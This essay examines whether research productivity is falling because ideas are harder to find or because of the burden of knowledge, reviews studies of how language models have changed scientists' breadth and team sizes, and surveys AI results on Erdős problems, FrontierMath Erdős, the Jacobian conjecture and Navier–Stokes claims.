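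Thorstad gives similar figures from other fields. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. These declines could have several causes. Stricter safety rules, for example, make drugs more expensive to approve even if scientists find promising molecules as easily as before.

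Bloom's measure also depends on counting growth in percentages. Suppose a research team adds two units to a technology every year. When the technology stands at 100 units, the team produces growth of 2%, but at 200 units the same work counts as 1%, so the team appears half as productive. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies a chip's capacity about three million times. In absolute terms, each chip researcher added far more capacity at the end of the period than at the start. Percentages may still be the right basis for studying living standards, but a fall in the measure does not necessarily mean researchers have fewer ideas.

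Alexey Guzey, whose objections Shkliarevsky summarises, argues that productivity statistics are a poor measure of innovation and that a few chosen industries can't establish a general trend. His answer to whether research productivity is falling is "We don't really know." Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, note that the alternative explanations have also drawn criticism.

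*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct challenge. It measures separately how well research spending produces ideas and how well ideas produce growth, which Bloom's measure combines. Using patents as a measure of ideas, it finds that American firms' patents per dollar of research increased between 1977 and 2021. A firm that raised its research spending by 1% obtained about 0.26% more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48% more by the 2010s. Results were similar for heavily cited patents and for those that broke new ground.

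The earlier evidence of a decline came partly from large listed companies, which account for a shrinking share of patents. Fort and colleagues also find that the link between a firm's patents and its growth has not weakened, although other influences on growth have weakened. Patents cover only some ideas, and the most important ideas may have become scarcer without affecting the number of patents. But if the results are right, part of the slowdown happens after invention, and a machine that made invention easier would not remove that part.

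### Why growth figures can't identify the cause

Jones's model allows for fishing out as well as the burden, and its equation for long-run growth shows why the two are so hard to tell apart. In simplified notation it is

*g* = *n*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *f* + *k*)

Here *g* is the growth rate of productivity and *n* is the growth rate of the population, which sets how fast the number of researchers can grow. The term *s*, between 0 and 1, measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. The term *f* is the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones, and is negative if ideas are running out. The burden is *k*, the rate at which inventors' knowledge narrows as technology advances, multiplied by how much their output depends on breadth.

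If a population grows at 1% a year and there is no duplication, a burden of *k* = 1 without fishing out gives growth of 1% ÷ 2, or 0.5%. Fishing out of *f* = −1 without a burden gives the same result. Economists therefore can't distinguish the two from growth statistics, and Jones says they may treat the burden either as an explanation of what looks like fishing out or as an additional obstacle.

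His patent estimates suggest that the burden explains only part of a decline as steep as Bloom's. Inventors start 0.66 years later each decade, or about 0.86 years later every 13 years, which is roughly 2% of a career from 29 to 65. If their output also fell in proportion to how often they switch fields, it would drop by a further 8%. Together these would reduce output by about a tenth over 13 years, while Bloom's measure falls by half. The calculation is rough, because field switching is an imperfect measure of breadth and a small loss of breadth could mean many fewer ideas. Still, most of the fall probably has another cause, such as fishing out or the method of measurement.

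### What changes when a researcher can be copied

Jones's theory depends on people being unable to transfer their knowledge directly, a limit that doesn't apply to machines that can be copied. One round of training serves every copy, so a training cost of *C* shared among *N* copies is *C* ÷ *N* each. If a growing stock of knowledge doubles *C*, running twice as many copies restores the original cost per copy.

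A single system can also learn from the literature of every field, so in Jones's model it would cover the whole circle of knowledge and need no partners. Castellacci and colleagues accept that AI could, in principle, let small teams do work that once needed large ones. But an inventor in the model has reached the frontier of knowledge, and a system that can recall the main results of every subject may still lack a specialist's depth. It also has to recognise which facts from other fields are relevant, and that takes reasoning as well as knowledge.

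Copying may make duplication worse. Inventors in Jones's model spread out around the circle because those who know the same things tend to have the same ideas, whereas identical copies would all be at the same point. If *s* were 0.5, 10,000 copies would produce only as much as 100 researchers with no overlap, since the square root of 10,000 is 100. Jones doesn't estimate *s*, and a developer could reduce the overlap by giving each copy a different problem. Using models from rival companies might not add much variety, however. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study that found highly correlated errors in chemistry and physics among leading models from four providers.

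A machine also gains less from having learned everything if people can skip much of what their predecessors learned. *Against the burden of knowledge* points out that chemistry replaced alchemy, and that symbolic equations replaced the long geometric arguments of the Greeks. Nobody has to master the older methods before using the newer ones. Jones allows that a scientific revolution could simplify a field, and that better teaching could lighten the burden.

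### Know-how, failures and errors

Some knowledge is never written down. Hoff and Mazor needed Faggin because he knew how to do the missing step, and a system trained on every published paper might not have learned how. Castellacci and colleagues describe how doctoral students acquire such tacit knowledge by struggling with poor drafts and programs that don't work. A model can get comparable practice in programming because it can run its code and check the results, but practice in a laboratory takes materials, equipment and time.

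Researchers also publish far fewer of their failures than their successes, so a model that learns from journals sees mostly what worked. An experienced chemist may remember that three students tried a reaction and got only tar. A machine without that knowledge would have to repeat the attempt, but if the failure were then recorded, none of its copies would need to try again.

The record also contains mistakes, and copying spreads them as efficiently as knowledge. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. They also warn that papers written with AI become training material for later models, which can then learn earlier models' errors. A human scientist can be just as wrong, but a colleague with a different education is more likely to notice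 the error than a copy of a model is to notice that model's errors.

Keeping copies up to date brings back some of the repeated learning that copying removed. Retraining can give every copy a new result, but until then each copy that needs the result has to look it up and fit it into its context window. If 1,000 copies read the same paper, the developer pays for 1,000 readings. This may cost little for a single paper because machines read so quickly, but the cost grows with the size of the literature and the number of copies.

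None of this affects fishing out, which concerns the ideas themselves. Thorstad notes that AI may well have cognitive advantages over people and still meet diminishing returns in research. In Jones's equation, copying could bring *k* close to zero but would leave *f* unchanged. It could also raise *n*, because the number of machine researchers doesn't depend on the birth rate. With *f* = −1, no burden and no duplication, increasing the number of researchers by 10% a year would give growth of 5%, compared with 0.5% when the number grows by 1%. Jones wrote the equation for people, so this is only a rough guide to machine researchers, but it shows that copying could speed up research even where fishing out is the whole problem. The gain would then come from parallel computation and not from easier learning.

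### An illustrative comparison

In an invented example, each researcher has 40 years to divide between training and research, and produces one idea per year of research. An earlier generation trains for 8 years and produces 32 ideas per person. A later generation has to train for 16 years, so it produces only 24 ideas per person.

If the burden causes the entire decline, training has doubled from 8 to 16 years, which leaves 24 years for research. If fishing out causes half of the decline, training has risen only to 12 years, which leaves 28. People then lose four ideas by starting later and another four because ideas have become harder to find, so each year of research now yields six-sevenths of an idea.

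In each case, a developer trains a model for as many years as it takes to train one person and divides those years among 1,000 copies. Each copy does 40 years' worth of work, minus its share of the training. Even when training takes 16 years, that share is only about six days.

| | Earlier generation | Later generation, all burden | Later generation, half fishing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of training | 8 | 16 | 12 |
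| Years of research per person | 32 | 24 | 28 |
| Ideas per year of research | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Ideas per person | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| Ideas per copy | 40 | 40 | 34 |

If the burden of knowledge causes the whole decline, the copies are unaffected and each produces 67% more ideas than a person. If fishing out causes half of it, each copy still produces 43% more than a person, but about a seventh less than it would have before the decline. People produce 24 ideas in both cases, so their output doesn't show how much a machine would gain.

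The results also depend on how many copies share the cost of training, which is far higher for a large model than the cost of educating one person. If training cost as much as 10,000 years of a copy's work, each of 1,000 copies would have a ten-year share and would produce only 30 ideas in the case where the burden explains everything. With a million copies, each share would be less than four days. A model that only a few specialists use could therefore still have much of the burden that wide use would remove.

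Over a longer period, fishing out matters more. Bloom and his co-authors estimate that the effort needed for steady growth doubles every 13 years, which would multiply it by about 8.4 over 40 years. If that increase came from the burden, copies would avoid nearly all of it. If the burden and fishing out each multiplied the effort by the same amount, the copies would still need 2.9 times as much effort (the square root of 8.4) to keep growth steady. The developer could supply it by running 2.9 times as many copies, as long as the extra ones didn't duplicate the others' work.

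## Scientists who use language models, and whether their work has broadened

If language models relieve people of the burden of knowledge, scientists should publish on a wider range of subjects, and their teams should shrink or at least grow more slowly. A biologist who can ask a model to explain a statistical method, for example, has less need for long training in statistics or for a statistician as co-author. Many scientists do use the models to learn. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for June and July 2026, when reading and acquiring knowledge accounted for more than 35% of scientific requests to ChatGPT.

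So far the prediction has only partial support. Individual scientists have begun to publish in more fields, but single papers have not become broader, and the evidence on team size is mixed.

### Broader authors and narrower papers

Nee and colleagues, who found that teams grew and papers narrowed between 2010 and 2022, also looked for a change after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their 47,959 articles come from six broad fields, with about 500 for each field in each year from 2010 to 2025. The public catalogue OpenAlex labels every article with up to three topics. The distance *d* between two topics is 1/3 if they share a subfield, 2/3 if they share only a field, and 1 if they belong to different fields. If *p* is a topic's share of the paper, the paper's breadth is

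*B* = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> × *p*<sub>*j*</sub> × *d*<sub>*ij*</sub>

with each pair of topics counted in both orders. A paper divided equally among three topics scores 0.22 if all three share a subfield and 0.67 if they come from three different fields. The decline from 2010 to 2022 was 0.014, about 3% of the distance between those two scores, so papers narrowed only slightly.

To test whether breadth changed after 2022, Nee and colleagues projected each field's earlier trend forward to 2025. Papers were narrower than projected in four fields and broader in two, and the average difference was small enough to be due to chance. Breadth also did not change more in subfields that had published a larger share of papers about AI before 2019. This second comparison provides little evidence about language models, because a historian or a surgeon can use ChatGPT even if their subfield published little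 about AI.

Scientists can also broaden their work while writing narrow papers, for example by publishing one on malaria and the next on batteries. Nee and colleagues measured this from the publication histories of about 1,300 authors. On a scale from 0 to 1, authors in 2023–2025 scored 0.033 higher for breadth over the previous five years than authors in 2010–2014. When the comparison used each author's last ten works instead, the difference fell to 0.017 and could have been due to chance. Part of the increase may come from people publishing more.

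Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a clearer change in a much larger study, *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, which followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. The average number of fields a scientist published in rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the level the earlier trend implied. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

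The choice of sample could exaggerate this increase. Zheng and colleagues included only scientists with at least three papers in the PubMed Central archive from 2023 to 2025, which favors people who were publishing actively in the years when breadth rose, and scientists who publish more papers have more chances to enter a new field. They report that the increase remains after they adjust for the number of papers, which answers most of this objection.

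### Who uses the models

Zheng and colleagues inferred AI use by scoring how closely a paper's wording resembles text written with a language model. The average score rose from 0.05 in 2021 to 0.19 in 2025. Since ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, they treat 0.05 as the expected score without AI help. They then compared 244,062 authors who averaged more than 0.15 after 2022 with 211,911 who averaged less than 0.05, matching them by career stage, field, type of country and productivity.

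The high-scoring authors already published across more fields before 2023, and the gap widened afterwards. Adventurous scientists probably took up language models more readily, and the models may have helped them work across still more fields. The two groups were about equally productive before 2023, but the high-scoring authors were more productive afterwards, so the evidence that language models raise output is stronger than the evidence that they create breadth.

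A paper's wording is a rough guide to whether a scientist used a language model. Bianchini and Coroama tried two detection methods and gave them up, partly because the methods flagged manuscripts published before language models were available. Judging by wording would also miss a scientist who learns immunology from a chatbot and then writes every sentence unaided, although that kind of use matters most for the burden of knowledge.

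Established scientists moved further from their previous work after 2022, while junior scientists hardly changed. If the difficulty of learning were the main obstacle to broader work, juniors might have gained most, since they have had the least time to learn. Zheng and colleagues suggest that juniors specialise because jobs and grants reward a recognisable line of research.

The other large shift was among scientists in low- and middle-income countries where English is not the main language, with China probably leading. Language models help these scientists write in English as well as understand new subjects. Castellacci and colleagues describe a study of 2.1 million preprints in which language models raised authors' output by 23.7% to 89.3%, with some of the largest gains among non-native English speakers. Help with writing may therefore explain part of what looks like wider knowledge.

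### Whether teams need fewer people

Bianchini and Coroama explain why a model might replace some of a colleague's work. Suppose a second author would improve an analysis by 10 units, but meetings and corrections would use up 6. If a model already supplies half of the improvement, the second author adds only 5, which is less than the 6 lost. Models can also explain one person's code or results to another, so a programmer has less reason to stay involved when colleagues write the paper. On this theory, scientists do fewer kinds of work even though models make them able to do more.

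Narrow roles are hard to interpret because they could have either of two causes. Jones expects people to specialise when the burden of knowledge grows, while Bianchini and Coroama expect them to divide tasks more sharply when language models lighten that burden. Jones is writing about what people know, and Bianchini and Coroama about which jobs they do on a project, but a list of who did what can't show which cause produced the narrow roles.

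Their evidence is 117,211 papers that the journal PLOS ONE published between 2018 and 2025. The journal asks authors to state who did what, using a standard list of 14 roles. The study sorts these roles into six kinds of task. By 2025 the share of a team that contributed to the ideas was 2.6 percentage points lower than in 2022, and the share that contributed to the writing was 2.7 points lower. In teams of ten, the first drop amounts to about one fewer contributor to the ideas for every four papers. The average author also took part in 0.08 fewer kinds of task.

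These changes are small, and they partly reverse earlier ones. Before adjustment for team size or field, authors took part in an average of 3.22 kinds of task in 2018–2019 and 3.21 in 2024–2025. The number had been rising before 2022 and fell afterwards. The estimate of how far roles have narrowed therefore depends on what would have happened without language models, which Bianchini and Coroama project from only four years of data, two of them during the pandemic.

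The study had no direct measure of AI use and treated the release of ChatGPT as a turning point for everyone. It had no comparison group of scientists without access, so it can't rule out other causes. The results also varied by field. Medicine departed from its earlier trend on all eight measures and economics on six, but the health professions departed on none, even though the sample has more papers from them than from economics.

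Bianchini and Coroama found these changes in newly formed teams, but teams whose exact members had published together before showed no clear break. They argue that established teams keep their habits even when a new tool would allow a different arrangement. If so, the full effect will take years to appear.

Zheng and colleagues also found that authors' roles had narrowed. Across 137,120 papers, the average author reported 4.56 of the 14 roles in 2025, down from 4.78 in 2022. But 128,613 of those papers came from the PLOS family of journals, which includes PLOS ONE, so the two studies probably share most of their material, and one only weakly confirms the other.

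The average PLOS ONE paper had 6.62 authors in 2018–2019 and 6.23 in 2024–2025, a fall of about 6%, but this is only one journal, and its mix of papers may have changed. Nee and colleagues found that teams in the six fields they studied were larger in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014, with no clear difference between subfields close to AI and those far from it.

Scientists also still collaborate with people in other fields. In 2025, the scientists Zheng and colleagues followed had collaborators from an average of 5.2 fields, compared with the 4.4 expected from the earlier trend. Among those with high AI-writing scores, however, the range of a person's papers depended less on the range of their collaborators, and this link weakened further after 2022. This is the nearest thing to evidence that a model can substitute for a colleague from another field, but it is indirect because the link was already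 weaker for these scientists before they had the tools.

### Older machine learning and the range of topics

The best-known study of AI in science seems to contradict the idea that scientists' work has broadened. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., Nature, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. Yet the AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other papers.

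Most of this evidence concerns older tools. Hao and colleagues distinguish a machine-learning era that lasted until 2014, a deep-learning era from 2015 to 2022 and a generative era from 2023. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional networks, used mainly on images. These tools analyse data and do little to help anyone learn a field's literature. A radiologist who wants a network to find tumours has to learn machine learning as well, or recruit somebody who knows it. The results for the generative era point the same way, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary.

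The researchers identified AI papers with a language model that read titles and abstracts. It scored 0.875 out of 1 against expert judgements, on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It found 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. A chemist who consulted a chatbot every day but did not mention AI in the title or abstract would count as a non-user.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from each discipline, then measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the typical distances.

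The comparison is between two groups of papers, so it does not show that science as a whole covered fewer topics after AI arrived. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, so a group of papers that all used electron microscopes might look narrow too. Hao and colleagues offer a more substantial explanation, that AI research gathers where data are plentiful. They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI work, as if many groups were working on one popular problem without building on each other's results.

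Their figures on team size do match the prediction. AI papers had 1.33 fewer authors on average, a difference of 19%, and most of the reduction was in junior scientists. But these figures again come mainly from the older tools, and a project that analyses existing data may need fewer people than one that has to collect its own.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the mixture of terms in papers from before and after the arrival of language models. The diversity of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In the health and life sciences it fell, and more steeply after 2022, but much of the decline disappeared once the analysis left out 105 stock phrases. The papers had come to resemble one another in format more than in subject. In measures based on a paper's text, a change in how scientists write may therefore look like a change in what they study.

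### Why a larger effect could still come

Many papers from 2023 report work that began before ChatGPT existed, and the data in all these studies end by 2025. The studies also include few students who began after 2022, because Zheng and colleagues required at least three publications before 2022, and Nee and colleagues could measure an author's breadth only from at least three earlier works. Language models could change these students' training the most, since they might train for less time or choose a wider subject. A scientist who finished a doctorate in 2015 had already done most of their training without language models.

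Easier access to answers may not give those students the same knowledge. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments in which people learned to program with a language model. Those who asked it for solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. The difference could matter for research, because depth has predicted citations better than breadth. Nee and colleagues found that papers published up to 2022 received more citations when their authors had more previous work in the subfield, whereas a broad record made no clear difference.

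A scientist who uses a chatbot is still limited by human reading speed and working memory, and may not know enough to notice the model's mistakes. A machine that did the research itself could therefore gain far more than these scientists have, but it would have to catch its own mistakes.

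## The Erdős problems and other mathematics solved by AI

Since late 2025, AI has solved open problems in mathematics, some with very little human help. Many of the best-documented cases are problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who set them out in papers and letters and often offered money for an answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the prizes ranged from $10 to thousands of dollars. The problems mostly concern whole numbers and networks of points. Some are central to their fields, while others never attracted much attention.

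The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the Erdős problems on a website in 2023. At the start of September 2026 it listed 1,217, of which 565 were solved and 652 open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). From the beginning of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems moved from open to solved. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI had helped move about 100 more to solved since October 2025. That figure comes from a public record that Terence Tao started.

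For most of those 100 problems, AI found a solution that somebody had already published. It used known techniques to solve others that few people had tried, and for a small number it produced a new proof that impressed experts.

### Solutions already in print

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about problem 339, which the site listed as open, and it pointed him to a paper with the answer. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the post drew a backlash because the solutions already existed, and Weil has since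 deleted it.

ChatGPT's success with problem 339 depended almost entirely on the knowledge store. The problem had already been solved, but the people interested in it didn't know that. ChatGPT had to recognise that the paper answered the question, which takes some understanding, but it didn't have to prove anything.

Two enthusiasts soon ran into the same difficulty. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used AI to solve problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977. The model may have found its proof independently or learned the old one in training. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn that it is often hard to tell how much of an AI solution was already in the literature.

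### Twenty techniques and a thousand problems

In a talk that Noahpinion quotes, Tao also suggests using AI to apply 20 known techniques to each of 1,000 problems and see which problems they solve. This approach doesn't depend on finding an old solution. Mathematicians usually work in small groups and spend months on a single hard problem.

Tao's sweep would involve 20,000 combinations. At an hour each and 2,000 working hours a year, it would take a mathematician ten years, and most of that time would produce nothing. A team led by Google DeepMind tried something similar in January 2026, running the company's Gemini model on 700 problems from Bloom's site. Quanta Magazine reports that the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, less than 2% of the total.

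Barreto and Price worked the same way on a smaller scale. They gave GPT-5.2 batches of problems and made each one sound easier than it was, because the model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. Price asked for a solution, gave it to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated the process until the argument seemed to work. In January 2026 they obtained a proof of problem 728, a question about when certain numbers are divisible by others. A separate AI program confirmed the logic, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

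AI's advantage over people in this kind of search probably comes mostly from repetition. Adamczewski and Bloom say many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. A competent mathematician could probably have solved them, but Tao points out that people would not go through 1,000 problems to find the 12 easiest. Knowledge matters less here than it did for problem 339, since one person could learn 20 techniques.

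But repetition only works with enough reasoning to fit a technique to a problem. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions, so the reasoning must have come mainly from the models. The sweep would fail if any one of these abilities were missing, so its success can't be divided among them by percentage.

Speed and repetition made an even larger difference in a project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, reports that Anthropic's Claude completed the translation in eleven days and produced about 14 million lines of code. That is roughly 15 lines a second, which suggests that many copies worked in parallel. The human project was expected to take a team of experts most of a decade. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so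 Claude had to fill in the details of a proof but didn't need to discover one. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project, says work remains because Claude took a different route through the literature.

### A counterexample to the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points the answer is five pairs, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and most mathematicians believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

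The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which specialists in this kind of problem did not usually use. Wide knowledge clearly helped, but the tools did not give a ready-made answer. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that July and left academia for OpenAI, called the result "an intimidating construction". Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it. Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

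On 1 August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented results on problems that the company said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Three of the problems were Erdős problems.

### FrontierMath Erdős and its fixed budget

It is hard to judge AI from these announcements because companies seldom report their failures. Tao (2026) adds in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that companies often keep the cost, the number of attempts and the amount of human help secret. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore worked with Bloom on a test, FrontierMath Erdős, that gives every model the same problems and resources.

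Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access or human help, but it could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so nobody needed to judge whether the argument was correct.

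A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that all the attempts cost over $220,000, an average of at least $44,000 per solved problem. The table shows how often Astra solved each one.

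| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every subset of *n* whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if its finite parts are extremely close to needing only two? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
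| 126 | Must the sums of pairs from a set of *n* numbers have many more than log *n* different prime factors? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can a certain limit on the number of links grow at every fractional rate in a given range? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Trying again helped with problems 548 and 571, but not with most of the others. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance, about 57 would have succeeded. Repetition is therefore much more useful when a problem is almost within a model's ability than when it is far beyond it.

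All five models had the same tools and limits, which suggests that something besides time and access to papers made the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, since the models also differ in what they learned during training and in how much work they can do for $300. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier test on other open conjectures, in which neither the library of papers nor a set of extra tools, including persistent memory, improved accuracy. A model may have already learned much of what is in such a library during training, but the result is still evidence against the idea that more stored text would be enough.

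The scores may understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. In a separate test, First Proof, AI systems wrote ordinary proofs for ten research problems that mathematicians had solved without posting the solutions online. On seven of the ten, at least one of four systems received a passing grade. The First Proof problems had short proofs, so they were probably easier as well.

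### A short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture

Problem 548 is a good case for separating reasoning from knowledge because Astra's proof is so simple. Erdős and Vera Sós proposed the conjecture in 1962. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges, and trees, which are connected graphs without loops. The conjecture states that a graph with *n* points and more than

(*k* − 2)*n* ÷ 2

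edges contains every tree with *k* points.

Suppose there are ten people, each friendship is an edge, and *k* is 4. The formula gives 10, so any group with 11 friendships should contain every tree with four points. One such tree is a person with three friends. This case is easy to prove, because if nobody had more than two friends, there could be at most 10 × 2 ÷ 2 = 10 friendships. It was harder to prove the same thing for trees of every shape and size.

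Astra's proof arranges the points of the graph in a line in every possible order and counts how many points in each line are joined to the first one. It then works out the total in two ways:

- Let *m* be the number of edges. Either end of an edge can be the first point, which gives 2*m* choices, and the other points can follow in (*n* − 1)! orders, where (*n* − 1)! means the product of all whole numbers up to *n* − 1. The total is exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)!.
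- If the graph does not contain a particular tree with *k* points, a step-by-step argument that builds up the tree shows that the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!.

The first total therefore cannot exceed the second. Dividing both by 2(*n* − 1)! shows that *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n* ÷ 2. A graph with more edges than this must contain the tree, as Erdős and Sós conjectured.

The proof uses counting and induction, which mathematics students learn early, so rare knowledge doesn't explain why Astra found it after people had failed for 64 years. A person can follow the argument without an unusually large working memory. The hard part was deciding what to count, and Astra's success at that looks like better reasoning. Speed may have helped Astra try and reject other ideas during the 20 hours of its successful attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that experts need time to establish how new the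 ideas in such proofs are.

### The Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, saying he had found the counterexample using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

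Alpöge's counterexample has three variables. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples with four or more, but the two-variable case is still open. Yang-Hui He says every mathematician he knows is now fixated on it and that he spent a month discussing it with chatbots.

A counterexample like this is much easier to check than a long proof. A computer can calculate the determinant and confirm that it is constant. If two different inputs then produce the same output, the map can't be reversed, because its inverse would have to send that output back to both inputs. In lecture notes published in November 2026, Yang-Hui He treats the result as settled. Tao has also written an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, which is cited in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026).

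It is less clear how Claude found the map. It might have tried a great many candidates, or recognised a reason why the conjecture should fail and built an example from it. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the prompts behind this year's announced results are not public, so expert users may have guided the models to an unknown degree. The counterexample doesn't show how Claude found it, because it would look the same either way.

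### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that one can break down in finite time. Genewein and colleagues specify that the result applies to the forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Yang-Hui He credits both an internal Claude model and Astra with work on the problem.

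Checking this result requires verifying every step of a long argument, whereas a short calculation is enough to check the Jacobian counterexample. Yang-Hui He still lists the result as "to be confirmed" and says he no longer knows whether five or six Millennium problems remain unsolved. No independent confirmation seems to have appeared by late November. Until experts have checked the argument, the result is weak evidence about any of the machine's abilities.

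On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which Yang-Hui He says address 372 open problems. Many come with Lean proofs. The manuscripts include solutions to many of the problems in Bloom's selection. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, including the five that Astra had already solved. Only two were solved in the original test, but OpenAI did not work within that test's limits, so the increase could come from a better model, more computation or both.

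Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, provided its statement of the problem matches the original. Manuscripts without a Lean proof need expert readers. First Proof used 30 referees for 39 submissions, and at that rate 722 submissions would need about 550 referees. Bloom already sees papers of 100 to 200 pages on his site that their human authors have not read, and he thinks nobody else will read them. Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than mathematicians can verify, explain and absorb them. He adds that AI writing often explains trivial steps at length and interesting ones only briefly, which makes it harder for people to learn what made a proof work.

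The manuscripts also provide little evidence about whether AI can choose good problems. In 2023, Yang-Hui He and his colleagues proposed the Birch Test, named after the mathematician Bryan Birch, as a standard for this. To pass, AI must produce a conjecture without human guidance that is clear enough to state and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. Yang-Hui He says no major conjecture from AI has passed. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his research finding the right statement is often much harder than proving it.

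## Finding connections between separate literatures

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small arteries in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold and cut off the blood. Nobody had published the idea before. He drew his evidence from two groups of medical papers with no citations connecting them, and did no experiments of his own.

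Papers on fish oil (A) showed that eating it changes the blood (B), for example by making it flow more easily. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome (C) suggested that such changes might relieve it. If A causes B and B helps with C, then A may help with C. Both sets of papers had been published, but specialists in one subject had little reason to read about the other.

In a second paper in 1987, Swanson set out the link by comparing 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on the blood and Raynaud's. A search of this kind can start from the disease. The searcher lists the bodily changes that papers associate with it, looks for substances that affect those changes, and drops any that papers already discuss together with the disease. The remaining substances are untested guesses for someone to read through.

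Such a chain can fail even when both halves are true, because fish oil might change the blood too little to matter. Researchers at Albany Medical College tested the treatment on 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes how patients were randomly assigned to take either 12 capsules of fish oil a day or an olive-oil placebo. Swanson reported that the researchers concluded fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay the tightening of their arteries. The trial was small, so the result is only encouraging support. The researchers also gave their own physiological reason for expecting a benefit, so they may have reached the idea independently.

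Swanson's case shows that reading alone can produce a hypothesis worth testing. Anyone could read 59 articles in a few weeks, but it was hard to know which 59 to put together.

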